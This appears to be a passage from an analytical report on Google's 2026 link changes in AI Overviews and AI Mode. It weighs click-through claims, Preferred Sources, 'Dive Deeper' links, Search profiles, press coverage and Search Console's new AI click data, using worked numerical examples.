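The other weakness is that the figure predates the arrival of Preferred Sources in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Stein and Zaidi had already written in December 2025, five months earlier, that people click through to a chosen site twice as often on average, so the clicks behind the figure must have come from ordinary results such as Top Stories. A label may prompt fewer extra clicks in an AI answer, which may already give people what they came for, than in a list of headlines, where they have to click to read more. Google repeated the figure in May 2026 and again that December, after six months of labels in AI answers, but gave no separate number for those answers.

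PPC Land's headline about "doubling" publishers' click-through rates also overstates Google's claim. Suppose a newspaper's articles appear 1,000 times, 50 of them to readers who have selected it as a preferred source. If those readers click 8% of the time and everyone else clicks 4% of the time, the newspaper gets 42 visits, compared with 40 if everyone clicked at the lower rate. Even if the label caused the whole difference, the newspaper's overall click-through rate would rise only from 4% to 4.2%. The newspaper would gain more if Google also showed its articles more often to readers who had selected it, but some of the extra clicks would otherwise have gone to other publishers in the same row.

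When the carousel reached AI Mode, publishers could not check for themselves how many clicks it brought them. Southern noted in August that clicks on the carousel could count in Search Console, but that no filter separated them from clicks on other links.

### Labels for subscriptions

A related "subscribed" label marks links to publications for which the reader has an active paid subscription. Budaraju announced it on May 6, 2026, for both AI Mode and AI Overviews. Google works with publishers to identify their subscribers, according to Thurrott's *Google’s AI Mode and AI Overviews Now Show More Links*.

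The marker might work because it shows subscribers that they can read the whole article. People who run into a few paywalls on unfamiliar news sites may stop trying to read them. Some subscribers may also have forgotten that they have the subscription, or not have noticed that the link led to a publication they pay for.

Google's claim that people were "significantly more likely" to click these links came from what it called early testing, which makes it somewhat more convincing than the figure for Preferred Sources. A natural test would show the same link to some subscribers with the marker and to others without it, so that any difference in clicks could be attributed to the marker. But Google didn't describe the test. If it compared links to people's subscriptions with links to everything else, it would have the same problem as the Preferred Sources figure, because people click more on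 publications they like enough to pay for. The word "significantly" also leaves the size of the effect unclear, since in statistics it can describe a tiny difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

A subscriber's visit won't produce a new subscription, but people who read what they pay for are presumably less likely to cancel. A news site that relies on advertising and has no subscribers doesn't benefit from the label.

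### Large outlets and loyal readers

All of these features help a website most when readers already know it. People can't select a newspaper they have never heard of, and the buttons for selecting one are mostly on publishers' own pages. Android Authority, for instance, has a button at the top of its reports on these Google changes, and Deccan Chronicle has a link on the page with AFP's story. A publisher that loses visitors to AI answers therefore has fewer chances to ask readers to select it, while one with a large audience can keep adding to its advantage.

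The carousel may favor well-known outlets even for readers who haven't chosen any Preferred Sources. An early screenshot in Search Engine Roundtable showed articles from The New York Times, Yahoo and others, but no Preferred Sources. This is weak evidence of bias, because it is only one example and large outlets publish a lot of breaking news.

Google says any website that publishes fresh content is eligible. The 600,000 sites that people have selected give this some support, since there can't be nearly that many large news organizations. Website Builder Expert shows that Coywolf, a technology blog, put the button on all its article pages. But a small number of sites could still have most of the selections. If the 100 most popular sites had 100,000 selections each and the rest had two each, the top 100 would hold about 89% of the total. Google has not published how many people chose each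 site.

When the carousel came to AI Mode, Stein said the goal was to make it easy to find "original coverage and a range of perspectives," as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Also Gains Link Carousels For Developing Topics* (2026) reports. In May Google extended a "Highly Cited" badge to more articles on the ordinary results page, which could help a small newsroom whose scoop others have followed up. Giving Preferred Sources priority in the carousel works against that range of perspectives, because the carousel shows only three cards at once and two articles from a reader's usual newspapers leave room for one from any other source.

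Publishers seem to have said little in public about who gains. Search Engine Roundtable, a small specialist publisher, welcomed the carousel both times and thought in June that it could "send nice traffic to publishers." The many buttons suggest that other publishers also think the setting is worth a little space on their pages, though adding one takes almost no effort.

Reader loyalty probably matters more here than a site's size. A regional newspaper with 2,000 devoted readers will often rank below national outlets in a search about an airline strike, but if those readers select it as a preferred source, it could appear ahead of the national outlets in those readers' carousels. The national outlets are still better off overall, because they have more devoted readers they can ask to select them. Sites that rely on one-time visitors have the least to gain. For example, people visit a consumer-advice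 website with a good page on refund claims once, when a flight goes wrong, and have little reason to select it.

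## Related-article links and creator names on videos

Google lists related articles at the end of some AI answers, where readers can find websites they don't already know. Google announced this list in May 2026 under the heading "Explore new angles." According to Budaraju, it links to articles and in-depth analyses on "different facets of your topic."

Google's example was a search about how cities have added green space. In the sample picture, the answer includes a table of benefits such as lower temperatures and better health. A list headed "Further Exploration" has links to more specific pages about a stream restoration in Seoul, planning in cities such as Singapore, and the High Line park in New York.

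PPC Land (2026) interpreted the list as a way to make the answer a starting point for reading. The list is separate from the answer's sources, so a website that supplied the temperature figures in the table might get a source link in the text but no place in the list, and a page on the High Line could appear in the list without having contributed to the answer. Budaraju's May post doesn't explain how Google picks the articles.

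### Thumbnails and "a more clickable design"

In October Google promised thumbnails and "a more clickable design" for these links, which it now labels "Dive Deeper." The new version took more than a month to appear. Keverenge (2026) reported on November 24, in *Google gives publishers more visibility in AI Mode with new 'Dive Deeper' links*, that the search consultant Glenn Gabe had spotted it in AI Mode that month. Keverenge described the rollout only in AI Mode, although Google had announced the change for AI Overviews too.

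Gabe's screenshot shows large blue links with thumbnails and a description of what each article offers. The search was about the stock market debut of the AI company Anthropic. One article was an exclusive interview with the company's chief executive, another explained the slump in its share price, and a third considered what very large stock market debuts mean for the economy. Keverenge pointed out that each article added something different.

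Thumbnails make links easier to notice, but the descriptions may matter more because they can show readers that an article has something the answer lacks. For example, Google can summarize the main facts of a stock market debut in a few lines, but someone who wants to read the full interview has to open the article.

### Links that come after the answer

The main weakness of the related articles is that, as Keverenge noted, readers have to scroll past the whole answer to find them, and those who already have the information they wanted may never scroll that far.

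If 1,000 people get an answer about the stock market debut, 300 of them reach the end, and 5% of those click on a related article, the articles get 15 visits in total. If the new design doubles that rate to 10%, they get 30, but the other 700 people still never see the thumbnails. A link near the top that all 1,000 people saw would need a click-through rate of only 3% to bring in as many visits.

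Someone who finishes a long answer and still wants more is probably more willing to read a long article than someone who clicks a link in the first line. Visits from links at the end could therefore be worth more to the publisher, but Google has published nothing on how long these visitors stay.

Google has also tested putting citation cards, the boxes that show an AI Overview's sources, at the end of the answer. On desktop, the cards normally appear to the right of the text. In September 2026, Gabe saw a version with the cards stacked at the bottom and nothing on the right. *Google AI Overviews Testing Citations Cards At Bottom Again* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google had tested variations of this in September 2025 and March 2026.

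Gabe liked the September version and thought the links looked "much more enticing down there." Schwartz also found it nicer than the earlier tests but was less sure about the position. In the normal design, some cards are visible before the reader does anything. In the test, readers saw only small link icons in the text until they clicked "Show more," unless Google expanded the answer automatically. Both reactions could be right, because cards at the bottom might get more clicks from the people who see them but be seen by fewer people. Schwartz suggested, with a smiley, showing the cards in both places.

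In September 2026, after two earlier tests, the cards still normally appeared on the right. The bottom position may have performed poorly, or Google may still have been working on the design. Google hasn't published results from any of the three tests.

For websites, moving the citation cards is riskier than adding related articles. The test moved links from beside the text to the bottom, so websites could lose visits if few readers scrolled that far. The reports on "Dive Deeper" don't mention Google removing any links to make room for it, so the listed websites are probably no worse off if readers ignore the related articles.

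Related articles also compete with other links for clicks. *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages* (Schwartz, 2026) describes links at the bottom of AI Overviews that look like ordinary links but open a follow-up question in AI Mode. In December, Schwartz showed a row of links that do the same in *Google AI Overviews Follow Up Query Carousel* (2026), though he called it rare and probably not new. Someone curious about Anthropic's share price could click one of these links expecting an article and get another AI answer.

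### What a Search profile contains

In the week of October 15, Google began a test in AI Mode that links creator and publisher names on video results to their Search profiles.

Google launched these profiles in the United States in June 2026. Google's *A new profile to help publishers and creators highlight their work on Search* describes them as a central place for a creator's or publisher's latest articles, videos and social posts. The owner can add a picture, a short biography, a website and social media accounts, and Google automatically collects posts from the linked accounts. According to PPC Land's *Google Search profiles give publishers a dedicated space in Discover*, owners can pin up to eight posts or videos from the past year and add up to eight web links, but they can't upload anything directly. The articles and videos therefore stay on the owner's website or on platforms such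 as YouTube, and visitors generally have to click again to read or watch them in full.

At launch, people could reach a profile on a phone by tapping a name in Discover, opening the profile's web address, or going through a knowledge panel (the information box that Google shows for notable people, places and things). The October test adds AI Mode as another route.

To get a profile, a creator or publisher originally needed at least 100,000 followers on YouTube, Instagram or X, or 300,000 on TikTok. In August 2026 Google lowered the threshold to 35,000, or 100,000 on TikTok, according to Android Authority's *You may now qualify for Google’s new Search profile* (2026). A month later Google lowered it again, to 10,000, for creators and websites in the United States, according to Southern's *Google Search Profiles Now Available At 10,000 Followers* (2026). Google's *Create a new Search profile*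 also lists 10,000 for all four platforms and sets a minimum age of 18.

The rule requires 10,000 followers on a single platform, such as TikTok, so a creator with 9,000 on each of the four doesn't qualify despite having 36,000 in total. Website visitors don't count either. A consumer-advice site with a million readers a month is ineligible if none of its social media accounts has 10,000 followers.

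Google may automatically generate a profile for creators who meet the requirements and already have a knowledge panel, and they can claim it later. Google has not said how the AI Mode test handles the names of creators without a profile, but the names presumably remain plain text.

Profiles were officially available to creators in the United States, India and Canada when the test began. Google had added India and Canada on October 6 and said Brazil would follow, according to *Google Search Profiles Expand To India & Canada & Brazil Coming Soon* (Schwartz, 2026). Gangwar, writing on October 15, still listed only the United States.

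Profiles also appeared in places outside the official list. Android Authority had noted reports of them in Brazil, France, Italy, Portugal and Spain by August. In late November, users reported that they could claim a profile in Spain or through accounts with addresses in Australia, Singapore and Dubai (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Profiles Rolling Out Globally*). Google confirmed the worldwide rollout on December 1. If Google continues the test, the clickable names could now apply to many more creators than in October.

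### From a creator's name to the creator's website

Suppose an airline refuses to pay the traveler whose flight moved by five hours. The traveler asks AI Mode what to do next, and the answer includes a video by a lawyer who specializes in passenger rights. Clicking the lawyer's name opens a Search profile with a biography, recent videos and a link to the law firm's website. The traveler has to click that link to read the firm's advice.

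Schwartz pointed out this extra step on a Google page, which is the main objection to the test. Google had handled names differently in May, when it promised previews of advice from online discussions and other firsthand sources. In Budaraju's example, a search about photographing the northern lights, the links show the name of a photography forum and lead to the full conversation there.

How many website visits the step loses depends on the alternative. If 40 people click the lawyer's name and 10 of them continue to the law firm's website, the firm gets 10 visits, while a direct link might have brought it nearly 40. But Google presented clickable names as new, so the alternative in October was probably a name nobody could click. Compared with that, the 10 visits are a gain, unless some of the 40 would otherwise have watched the video and found the firm's website through it.

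Unlike a direct link, the profile shows who made the video and what else that person has published, which is useful when the subject is legal advice and the name is unfamiliar. The traveler can see whether the lawyer regularly covers airline disputes or usually makes videos about divorce. The profile is weak evidence of expertise, however, because owners write their own biographies and a large following shows only that someone is popular.

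People can also follow a creator from the creator's profile, which makes them more likely to see that creator's work in Discover. The traveler could come across the lawyer's next video there without searching for passenger rights again. Since December, following a creator also adds them to the user's Favorites in Search.

Google controls this connection, however, whereas a publisher with a newsletter has its readers' email addresses and decides when to write to them. A follower on Google is only "more likely" to see the publisher's work, and Google could change how much a follow counts. EMARKETER's *Google Search profiles test Discover as referral hedge for marketers* recommended the profiles as a new place for brands and creators to be found outside social media. It also argued that Google has a financial reason to keep publishers producing the content its results depend on, since Search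 brought in $60.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 55% of the company's revenue.

The arrangement seems better for video creators than for news publishers. A creator who earns money from YouTube loses little if a viewer goes from the profile to another of the creator's videos, and Google benefits too because it owns YouTube. A newspaper that posts videos to attract readers needs them to reach its own website, but they may look through its headlines on the profile, follow it, and leave without visiting the site.

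*Google Search Profiles Goes Global With Analytics* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google has promised to give profile owners data on "top-performing posts and overall reach" within weeks. Reach usually means how many people saw something. A newspaper in the AI Mode test would find it more useful to know how many people clicked its name and then went on to its website, but Google has not said whether it will provide that number.

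## How publishers, search specialists and the press received the changes

Google presented the October changes as a convenience for people who search. Abu-Fadel reported that the company wanted to make exploring the web "simpler, more visual, and more engaging." General news outlets mostly covered the changes alongside publishers' warnings that AI answers are reducing their traffic, while search specialists asked whether anyone would click the new links.

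Google published its post at noon New York time. Schwartz, Li and Gangwar published their reports within the same minute, as did Southern (2026) in *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses*. They had presumably received the material in advance, so they were judging Google's descriptions and sample pictures before they could see how people used the links.

### One AFP story under several headlines

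The news agency AFP mentioned lost traffic in its first sentence. In Deccan Chronicle's version, Google was making links more prominent "as brands and news publishers warn of a sharp decline in their traffic." In Geo News' *Google expands visibility of news links in AI-powered search results* (2026), publishers warn that AI summaries are diverting users from their websites. AFP supported the warning with studies of clicks, traffic figures from the analytics company Chartbeat and a complaint by French newspapers. It quoted no publisher on the announcement, and nobody at Google on whether the warnings had prompted it.

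The word "as" only means that the two things happened at the same time. Some outlets suggested a stronger connection in their headlines. The Paraguayan newspaper La Nación ran AFP's story as *Google reforma las búsquedas con IA para favorecer a medios* (2026), which translates as "Google reforms AI searches to favor media outlets," and the headline continues "after loss of traffic." In Ukraine, InternetUA published *Google змінить пошукову видачу з ШІ після скарг видавців на падіння трафіку* (2026), or "Google will change AI search results after publishers' complaints about falling traffic."

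Neither article supports its headline with a statement from Google. La Nación says, as AFP had, that Google acted "while" publishers were warning of lost traffic, and InternetUA describes the complaints as the background to Google's decision. Publishers had been complaining since long before October, so it isn't surprising that the announcement came after complaints. "To favor media outlets" is also a poor description of the changes as a whole, because the official-websites section sends people to airlines and government agencies, and the carousel can include social media posts and forums, as AFP noted.

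Folha de S.Paulo, a large Brazilian newspaper, covered the changes on its business site. C-Level's *Google aumentará visibilidade de notícias e links em seu Modo IA* (2026) has a cautious headline about the visibility of news and links, and says Google acted "amid" complaints from brands and the press. The subheading is less cautious, saying that the ranking should change so that users' favorite sites appear above others. Readers could easily think this refers to the ordinary results. The article mentions this priority only after describing the carousel.

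Four of the five outlets ran AFP's story, and the fifth, InternetUA, credits Folha as a source, along with The Verge and Google's own post. Although the reports appeared on three continents and in four languages, their agreement mostly reflects AFP's choice of context rather than views that journalists reached independently.

Technology sites put less weight on the complaints in their own reports. Li said Google was "continuing its work" on links. Gangwar's headline was about making websites easier to find, and only at the end of the article did Gangwar wonder whether the new links could offset the traffic that many publishers have lost. Fraga (2026) raised this doubt near the top of *Google reformula buscas com IA para tentar levar mais cliques aos sites*, published on a Brazilian site that follows Google. Fraga described the changes as an attempt to bring websites more clicks, with an uncertain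 effect on their traffic.

By October, reporters routinely covered changes to Google's links in the context of publishers' lost traffic, as they had with earlier redesigns. The Verge's story on the February pop-ups, which the Jordanian site Ammon News ran as *Google’s AI search results will make links more obvious*, mentioned concerns that AI results were "tanking traffic" to publishers. The Next Web's article on the May changes, *Google’s AI Overviews killed 58 per cent of publisher clicks* (2026), was blunter and said Google was adding a section of links "to bring some back."

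### Whether Google mentioned the complaints

In the passages that reporters quoted from the October announcement, Google talked about helping people find sources and explore further, and did not mention complaints or lost traffic. Schwartz observed that Google always says such updates are meant to encourage people to click through to publishers and creators.

Google had answered the complaints more directly in August 2025. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, acknowledged "some questions about what this means for traffic to websites from Google" in a post whose title gave the company's answer, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025). If Google believes its AI features are good for websites, it can hardly present new links as a way to repair damage from them. This may be why it left the subject out in October, though it could also have thought a post about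 new features was the wrong place for it.

The connection AFP drew is still reasonable. Google knew about the complaints and had been answering them for over a year, and more visible links are an obvious response. But the motive is the journalists' inference, and Google might have had other reasons to improve the links. For example, it tells users to check AI answers against their sources, which is easier when the links are beside the text.

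### What search specialists wanted to know

Schwartz gave the most detailed reaction. "I commend Google for trying," he wrote on Search Engine Roundtable, but he said it "feels as if" its attempts to get people to click through from AI answers keep failing. He said he had lost count of the updates and that Google had promised more prominent links and more clicks with each one.

The word "feels" suits Schwartz's evidence, since he cited no figures for clicks before or after any earlier redesign. He could not have found them in Google's reports for website owners, which did not yet show clicks from AI answers. Even an effort that slowed the loss of visits would feel like a failure to a website owner whose traffic was still falling.

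Schwartz therefore asked Google for the click numbers. In an article whose full headline ended with "Won't Show Click Data," he told readers that clicks are the metric website owners find most helpful and also "the number one metric for Google Ads." Google already counts clicks for its advertisers, many of whom pay by the click, so it would be hard for the company to argue that clicks are too difficult to count or of little interest. Google replied that it was still working with website owners to learn which insights would help them, and that "we'll introduce additional metrics over time."

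Less than seven weeks later, on December 1, Google added clicks from AI answers to Search Console. Its reply to Schwartz, which said "over time", looks better in hindsight because the change came soon. His complaint was still accurate when he made it, and Google has not said whether requests like his affected the timing.

In Search Engine Journal, another trade publication, Southern presented the October news as a change in where links appear, reporting that Google was moving inline links higher and expanding the carousels that highlight Preferred Sources. Two days later, *Rank Tracker Data, ChatGPT Tags & AI Search Links* (Southern, 2026), a weekly round-up, covered the story alongside several others, including news that some links from ChatGPT had lost the tags that let websites identify where a visitor came from. People who work in search seem to have treated the announcement as routine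 news.

Few other specialists seem to have published an opinion on the announcement as a whole. The consultant Glenn Gabe came closest to trying the features. He spotted the "Dive Deeper" links and had liked the source cards at the bottom of an AI Overview.

Gabe was much less happy about another change. In late August, Google began expanding some AI Overviews automatically. Previously, users saw the start of the summary and could press "Show more" to read the rest. When a summary expands automatically, they see all of it, then a box inviting another question, and then the ordinary links, according to Pixel Magazine's *Google empurra respostas de IA ainda mais acima nos resultados* (2026). On a phone, it can take several swipes to reach those links. Gabe posted two examples on X and warned of "big problems for sites that rank in the 10-blue links," meaning the ordinary results, according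 to a daily recap by Search Engine Roundtable (2026).

It is unclear how many searches this affects. Pixel Magazine reported that Jay Peters, a journalist at The Verge, saw the automatic expansion in a large share of test searches before it almost disappeared and then returned intermittently. Even a search for the best game on the Switch 2 console, one of the most reliable triggers, did not produce the expansion every time or in every browser.

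The expansion matters to the reception of the October changes because a reader who sees the whole summary at once also sees all of its inline links, including those that "Show more" used to hide. A website with one of those links may gain from the expansion, while one that appears only in the ordinary results is now further down the page. Google can therefore truthfully say that it is making links in AI answers more visible, and Gabe that it is making other links harder to reach.

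### Almost no public response from publishers

No publisher or publishers' association appears to have commented publicly on the October announcement. The coverage does include complaints from publishers, but these are about AI search in general, and most were made to regulators before October.

Apig, which represents French daily newspapers, went to France's competition authority in August 2026. DMG Media, the owner of the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator about steep falls in click-through rates in 2025, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That article summarizes a feature in The Verge about a two-year dispute, so the publishers' complaints were not a reply to Google's announcement, although the article came out 11 days after it.

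One US critic is Danielle Coffey, the president of the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' association. When Google was introducing AI Mode, she called the blue links "the last vestige of hope" for any sort of revenue, in Digiday's *The winners and losers of Google’s AI Mode*. Her remark predates the October 2026 changes, so it doesn't show whether she would welcome more links in AI answers or consider them a poor substitute for the old results page.

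The silence is a little surprising, because the News/Media Alliance issued a statement the same day Google said it would explore letting websites opt out of its AI features, calling itself "cautiously optimistic." Publishers had been asking for some control over Google's use of their work, which an opt-out would give them. They may not have thought a link design worth a statement, because it leaves that control with Google.

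There are also more ordinary explanations. Google was still testing two of the five changes, had not named the countries that would get the carousels, and gave publishers no figures to dispute. Some publishers may also have given Google their views privately.

### Do repeated redesigns show that Google is learning?

Google announced changes to these links in December 2025 and in February, May and October 2026. Four rounds in about ten months could mean that Google is gradually finding out what works, or that nothing has worked because the problem is the AI answer itself and better links can't solve it.

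The argument that Google is learning as it goes starts with its practice of testing link designs. Search Engine Journal reported that Stein wrote in August 2025 that his team had been "experimenting with how and where to show links." After the February update, Search Engine Journal called the pattern "consistent" and thought the new preview cards gave readers enough context to decide whether to click. Google also seems willing to leave out a design it has tested. In March, it tested cards that added a click to links on brand names, but it did not include them in the May announcement.

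All of this is evidence that Google experiments, but weaker evidence that the experiments are meant to send visitors to websites. Google has not explained how it judges a design. A design could pass its tests because people are more satisfied or ask more follow-up questions, without bringing websites more visitors. The most relevant result Google has offered, from the early testing of subscription labels that Budaraju mentioned in May, is about clicks, but only by people who were already paying for the publication.

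Search Engine Journal also made the best argument on the other side when it accepted in May that people may be more inclined to click a link placed next to the text it supports. It added that this doesn't change the zero-click rate for queries "the AI response fully satisfies."

A redesign can succeed on Google's terms and still disappoint the people who depend on visits from search. In an invented example, an AI answer appears on 1,000 searches, giving 700 people everything they wanted and leaving 300 who would like to read more. Before the redesign, 60 of the 300 click a link, and afterwards 90 do. Google could fairly call this a 50% increase. But if the same searches used to produce 400 visits, websites are still 310 short, and they would be 100 short even if all 300 people clicked. Nobody has published the real split between satisfied and unsatisfied readers.

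However, good link design, such as the descriptions in "Dive Deeper," could move some people from the 700 to the 300.

Skeptics can also point out that publishers' traffic from Google kept falling while Google was redesigning the links. AFP cites Chartbeat's figures for the year to July 2026, which included the first three rounds of redesign. The redesigns did not reverse the decline, but publishers might have lost more visits with the old links, since AI Mode also became available worldwide during that year.

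Google's position has moved some way toward the skeptics' argument. In a November interview, Reid said that "people don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI*). Reid also gave examples of websites that AI can easily replace and others that it can't. A more visible link is unlikely to help a replaceable site much, because the AI has already given the reader what the site offers.

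## What website owners can measure about clicks from AI answers

In June 2025, Google began counting clicks and impressions from AI Mode in Search Console, but mixed them into each site's overall search totals. Owners had almost no way to separate them from ordinary results, according to PPC Land's *google finally gives search console its own generative ai visibility reports*.

On June 3, 2026, Google launched a separate report for AI Overviews and AI Mode, and another for AI features in Discover. Owners could see how often their links appeared by date, country and device, and which of their pages Google had linked to, according to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). The new report left out clicks, which Google still counted only in the site's overall total.

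Search Console's AI search data begin on May 18, 2026, according to Durante's *AI Search Data Is Now in Google Search Console*. Google had announced its May link changes 12 days earlier, so owners have no figures from before the announcement to compare with later ones. Some small sites may have no figures at all. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* cites John Mueller of Google as saying that the report appears only when there is enough data.

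In October, Google responded to Schwartz's requests for click data by saying it would "introduce additional metrics over time," as it had promised in June. It introduced them for sites worldwide on December 1.

Google also had to give publishers in the United Kingdom click data by December 3, according to *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). This deadline probably explains the timing better than the requests do, although it doesn't explain why Google released the data everywhere.

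Owners still can't see the individual searches that led to an AI answer. Google says showing them would conflict with its privacy rules because so many are unique, so it is grouping them into topics instead (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*).

### Where links lead and how Google counts them

Not every link in an AI answer leads to an outside website, so an answer can gain links without giving readers any new way to leave Google. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web*, sorted the links in AI Overviews by destination and looked at how Search Console counts them.

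| What the reader clicks | Where it leads | What Search Console counts |
|---|---|---|
| Inline link or source card for a web page | The website | An impression when the link appears, and a click when the reader follows it |
| Source icon or "Show all" button | A list of sources on Google | Impressions for the sites in the list once it opens, but no click yet |
| Underlined term | A new Google search | No click for a website |
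| Follow-up question | Another AI answer | A new search, with its own impressions and clicks |
| Creator's name on a video | A Search profile on Google | No click for the creator's website |

The entries for underlined terms and creators' names follow from Google's definition of a click, which requires the user to reach the owner's site. Google says the underlined terms help people "discover relevant websites," according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Official* (2025). They may, but a user who clicks one first sees another page of Google results.

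An impression requires a visible link. If an AI Overview recommends a shop by name without linking to it, the shop gets no impression, according to SEO Sherpa's *Google Explains How Impressions Are Counted in AI Mode and AI Overviews*. A link behind a button counts only once the reader reveals it. Search Engine Journal said this might explain why some owners find fewer impressions in the report than they expect from live results.

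According to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, the report's main chart counts two links to the same website in one AI answer as a single impression. A site's total therefore stays the same if Google adds a second inline link to an answer that already links to the site, even though readers have another chance to click. The total rises when Google links to the site in answers that previously left it out. The table of individual pages, however, counts each page separately.

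Search Console also can't show whether Google has moved a link higher in an AI Overview, because Google assigns every link in the overview the same position. Search Engine Land reported that in AI Mode, each card, image block or carousel has its own position.

Wilson-Beales (2026) pointed out in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found* that Google doesn't say in its help pages whether the AI report includes clicks on headlines in a Top Stories carousel inside an AI Overview. If it does, a newspaper may have a good click-through rate because of those headlines, even though hardly anyone clicks the articles cited in the summary.

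### More impressions without more visits

Suppose Google links to a consumer-advice site's page on refunds in 2,000 AI Overviews a month, always in the part that readers see only after pressing "Show more." A quarter of the readers press it, so the page gets 500 impressions. Ten readers click the link, so its click-through rate is 2%.

Google then starts expanding these AI Overviews automatically, as it began doing with some in late August. If Google counts the link as shown to everyone, the page now gets 2,000 impressions. But the additional 1,500 readers wouldn't have pressed the button, and none of them clicks the link. The site still gets 10 visits, so its click-through rate falls to 0.5%.

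The same 10 people visited the page even though impressions quadrupled. With only the June version of the report, the owner would see the rise in impressions and might celebrate. If the report also showed the lower click-through rate, the owner might conclude that the page had become less appealing.

Clicks from AI answers can also rise just because readers click there instead of on the site's ordinary listing. The overall search report includes the AI clicks, so owners can check for this by subtracting them to get the clicks on everything else.

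Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter for publishers, found a similar pattern on real websites. AI impressions in Search rose on every site between the two periods compared, while click-through rates fell on most. Visits didn't necessarily fall, because clicks would still increase by 20% if impressions rose by 50% and the click-through rate fell by a fifth. Wilson-Beales warned that the sites weren't a fair sample of the web.

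### The first click figures

Schwartz (2026) collected figures from about ten websites the day after the data appeared (*Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*). Together, the sites had 165 million impressions in AI answers and about 250,000 clicks, a click-through rate of 0.15%. Rates for individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%.

One very large site accounts for 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks behind the 0.15% average, so that figure reflects this site more than what a typical owner should expect. The other sites together have about 12 million impressions and 79,000 clicks, a click rate of roughly 0.7%.

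The comparison with the rest of Search is also mixed. Schwartz's own site had a click-through rate of 0.7% in AI answers and 0.4% in Search overall, but other sites had a lower rate in AI answers. In Schwartz's polls of search specialists, somewhat more people reported a lower rate in AI answers than a higher one. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) describes an early check of ten sites, in which the AI rate was less than half the rate for web search.

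In Google's announcement, Loew was more positive, writing that among sites that appear in Google's AI features every day, "50% see a higher click-through rate" there than in Search overall. The other half have the same rate or a lower one, so the typical site does about equally well in both.

Google's figure and the ten-site check can both be right. Google counts a blog with 100 impressions a day the same as a newspaper with a million. If the blog's click rate from AI answers rises and the newspaper's falls sharply, half of the sites have a higher rate, but their combined rate is much lower.

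Click-through rates are also a poor way to compare AI answers with the rest of Search. A link behind "Show all" gets an impression only when a reader presses the button, and those readers are probably more likely to click. This raises the click-through rate for AI answers without bringing the site more visits.

The new figures also don't show what visitors do once they arrive. Liz Reid of Google has argued that some of the clicks AI Overviews replaced were "bounce clicks," from people who opened a page and quickly returned to Google. Search Engine Journal noted that Reid gave no data for this. The report doesn't provide that data either, because it counts a person who leaves after two seconds the same as one who reads the whole article.

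### A site that left AI answers for 28 days

Before Google released click data, Cyrus Shepard, a website owner who writes the search newsletter Zyppy Signal, used Google's new opt-out setting to withdraw a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode while keeping it in the ordinary results. In *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (2026), he estimated from this test that AI answers had supplied about 21% of the site's clicks from Google.

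The site's links disappeared from AI answers within an hour of Shepard opting out. They had been getting 500 to 1,000 impressions a day, about 10% of the site's total in Search. Shepard opted back in after 28 days, and the impressions returned almost as quickly. Search Console's total included clicks from AI answers, so Shepard could compare total clicks with and without the AI links and attribute the difference to those links.

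The estimated click-through rate was 0.9% for the AI links, compared with about 0.4% for the site overall. If the site had 7,500 impressions a day, including 750 from AI, it would get 30 clicks a day at the overall rate. At 0.9%, the AI links would supply 6.75 of those clicks, or 22.5%. Shepard's 21% presumably comes from the unrounded figures.

The estimate is less precise than it looks. Shepard gave 0.7% to 1.1% as a reasonable range for the AI click-through rate. With the same round numbers, the AI share of clicks could be from 17.5% to 27.5%.

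Shepard also found that the site's ordinary listings had a click-through rate about 2.3% higher while the site was in AI answers. The suggested explanation is that people trust a website more when they see it twice on the same page. This fits the finding that the increase was largest for the pages that appeared most often in AI answers. Adding these extra clicks brings the total effect to about 23%.

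This second finding is much weaker than the first. The site in the example above gets about 23 ordinary clicks a day, or about 650 in four weeks. A 2.3% increase would add about 15 clicks to that total, but chance alone would typically move it by about 25. Shepard's analysis may have used more detailed data than these totals, but *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) rightly calls the lift only "possible."

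The 21% could also be inaccurate if something else changed between the two periods. Google made the opt-out available worldwide in August, and Shepard published the results on November 5. Between those dates, Google began expanding some AI Overviews automatically and announced the October link changes. Demand for the site's subjects may have changed too. Comparison with a similar site that stayed in AI answers throughout would have helped separate these effects from that of the opt-out.

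Shepard warned that this was one experiment on one site and that results for other sites could be higher or lower. The site may also be unusual because Shepard had put a fair amount of work into getting AI answers to cite it, and a site that rarely appears in them has fewer clicks to lose.

Shepard's test measured the traffic the site lost by being left out of AI answers. It doesn't show that AI answers increased the site's traffic, because Google can still show an answer that draws on and links to other websites when a site opts out. A site might have lost half its visits when AI Overviews arrived and still lose a fifth of the rest by opting out. Measuring the first loss would require comparing searches with an AI answer to the same searches without one.

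Shepard can now check the 0.9% figure directly in Search Console. But opting out can still show how many readers would find the site anyway, which the click data can't. Wilson-Beales likewise advised publishers to treat their AI clicks as traffic they could lose by opting out, since some of those readers may come through ordinary results instead. Abu-Fadel reported that some publishers, including the Daily Mail, were waiting for the click data before trying the opt-out.

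### Measuring the October changes

An owner could start by comparing clicks before and after October 15. The click data seem to go back far enough for at least some comparison, since Wilson-Beales could compare two periods on the day the data came out. But the result would be hard to interpret because the changes didn't all arrive on October 15; the "Dive Deeper" links appeared only in November. Schwartz also reported that the first inline link in AI Overviews was moving down the text during the same weeks.

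Website owners can break down the figures in the AI report by page, country, device and date, but not by type of link. If Google showed a newspaper its clicks from inline links, carousels and "Dive Deeper" separately, the newspaper could see whether "Dive Deeper" clicks grew once the thumbnails appeared. If inline links lost clicks at the same time, that would suggest readers were just choosing a different link.

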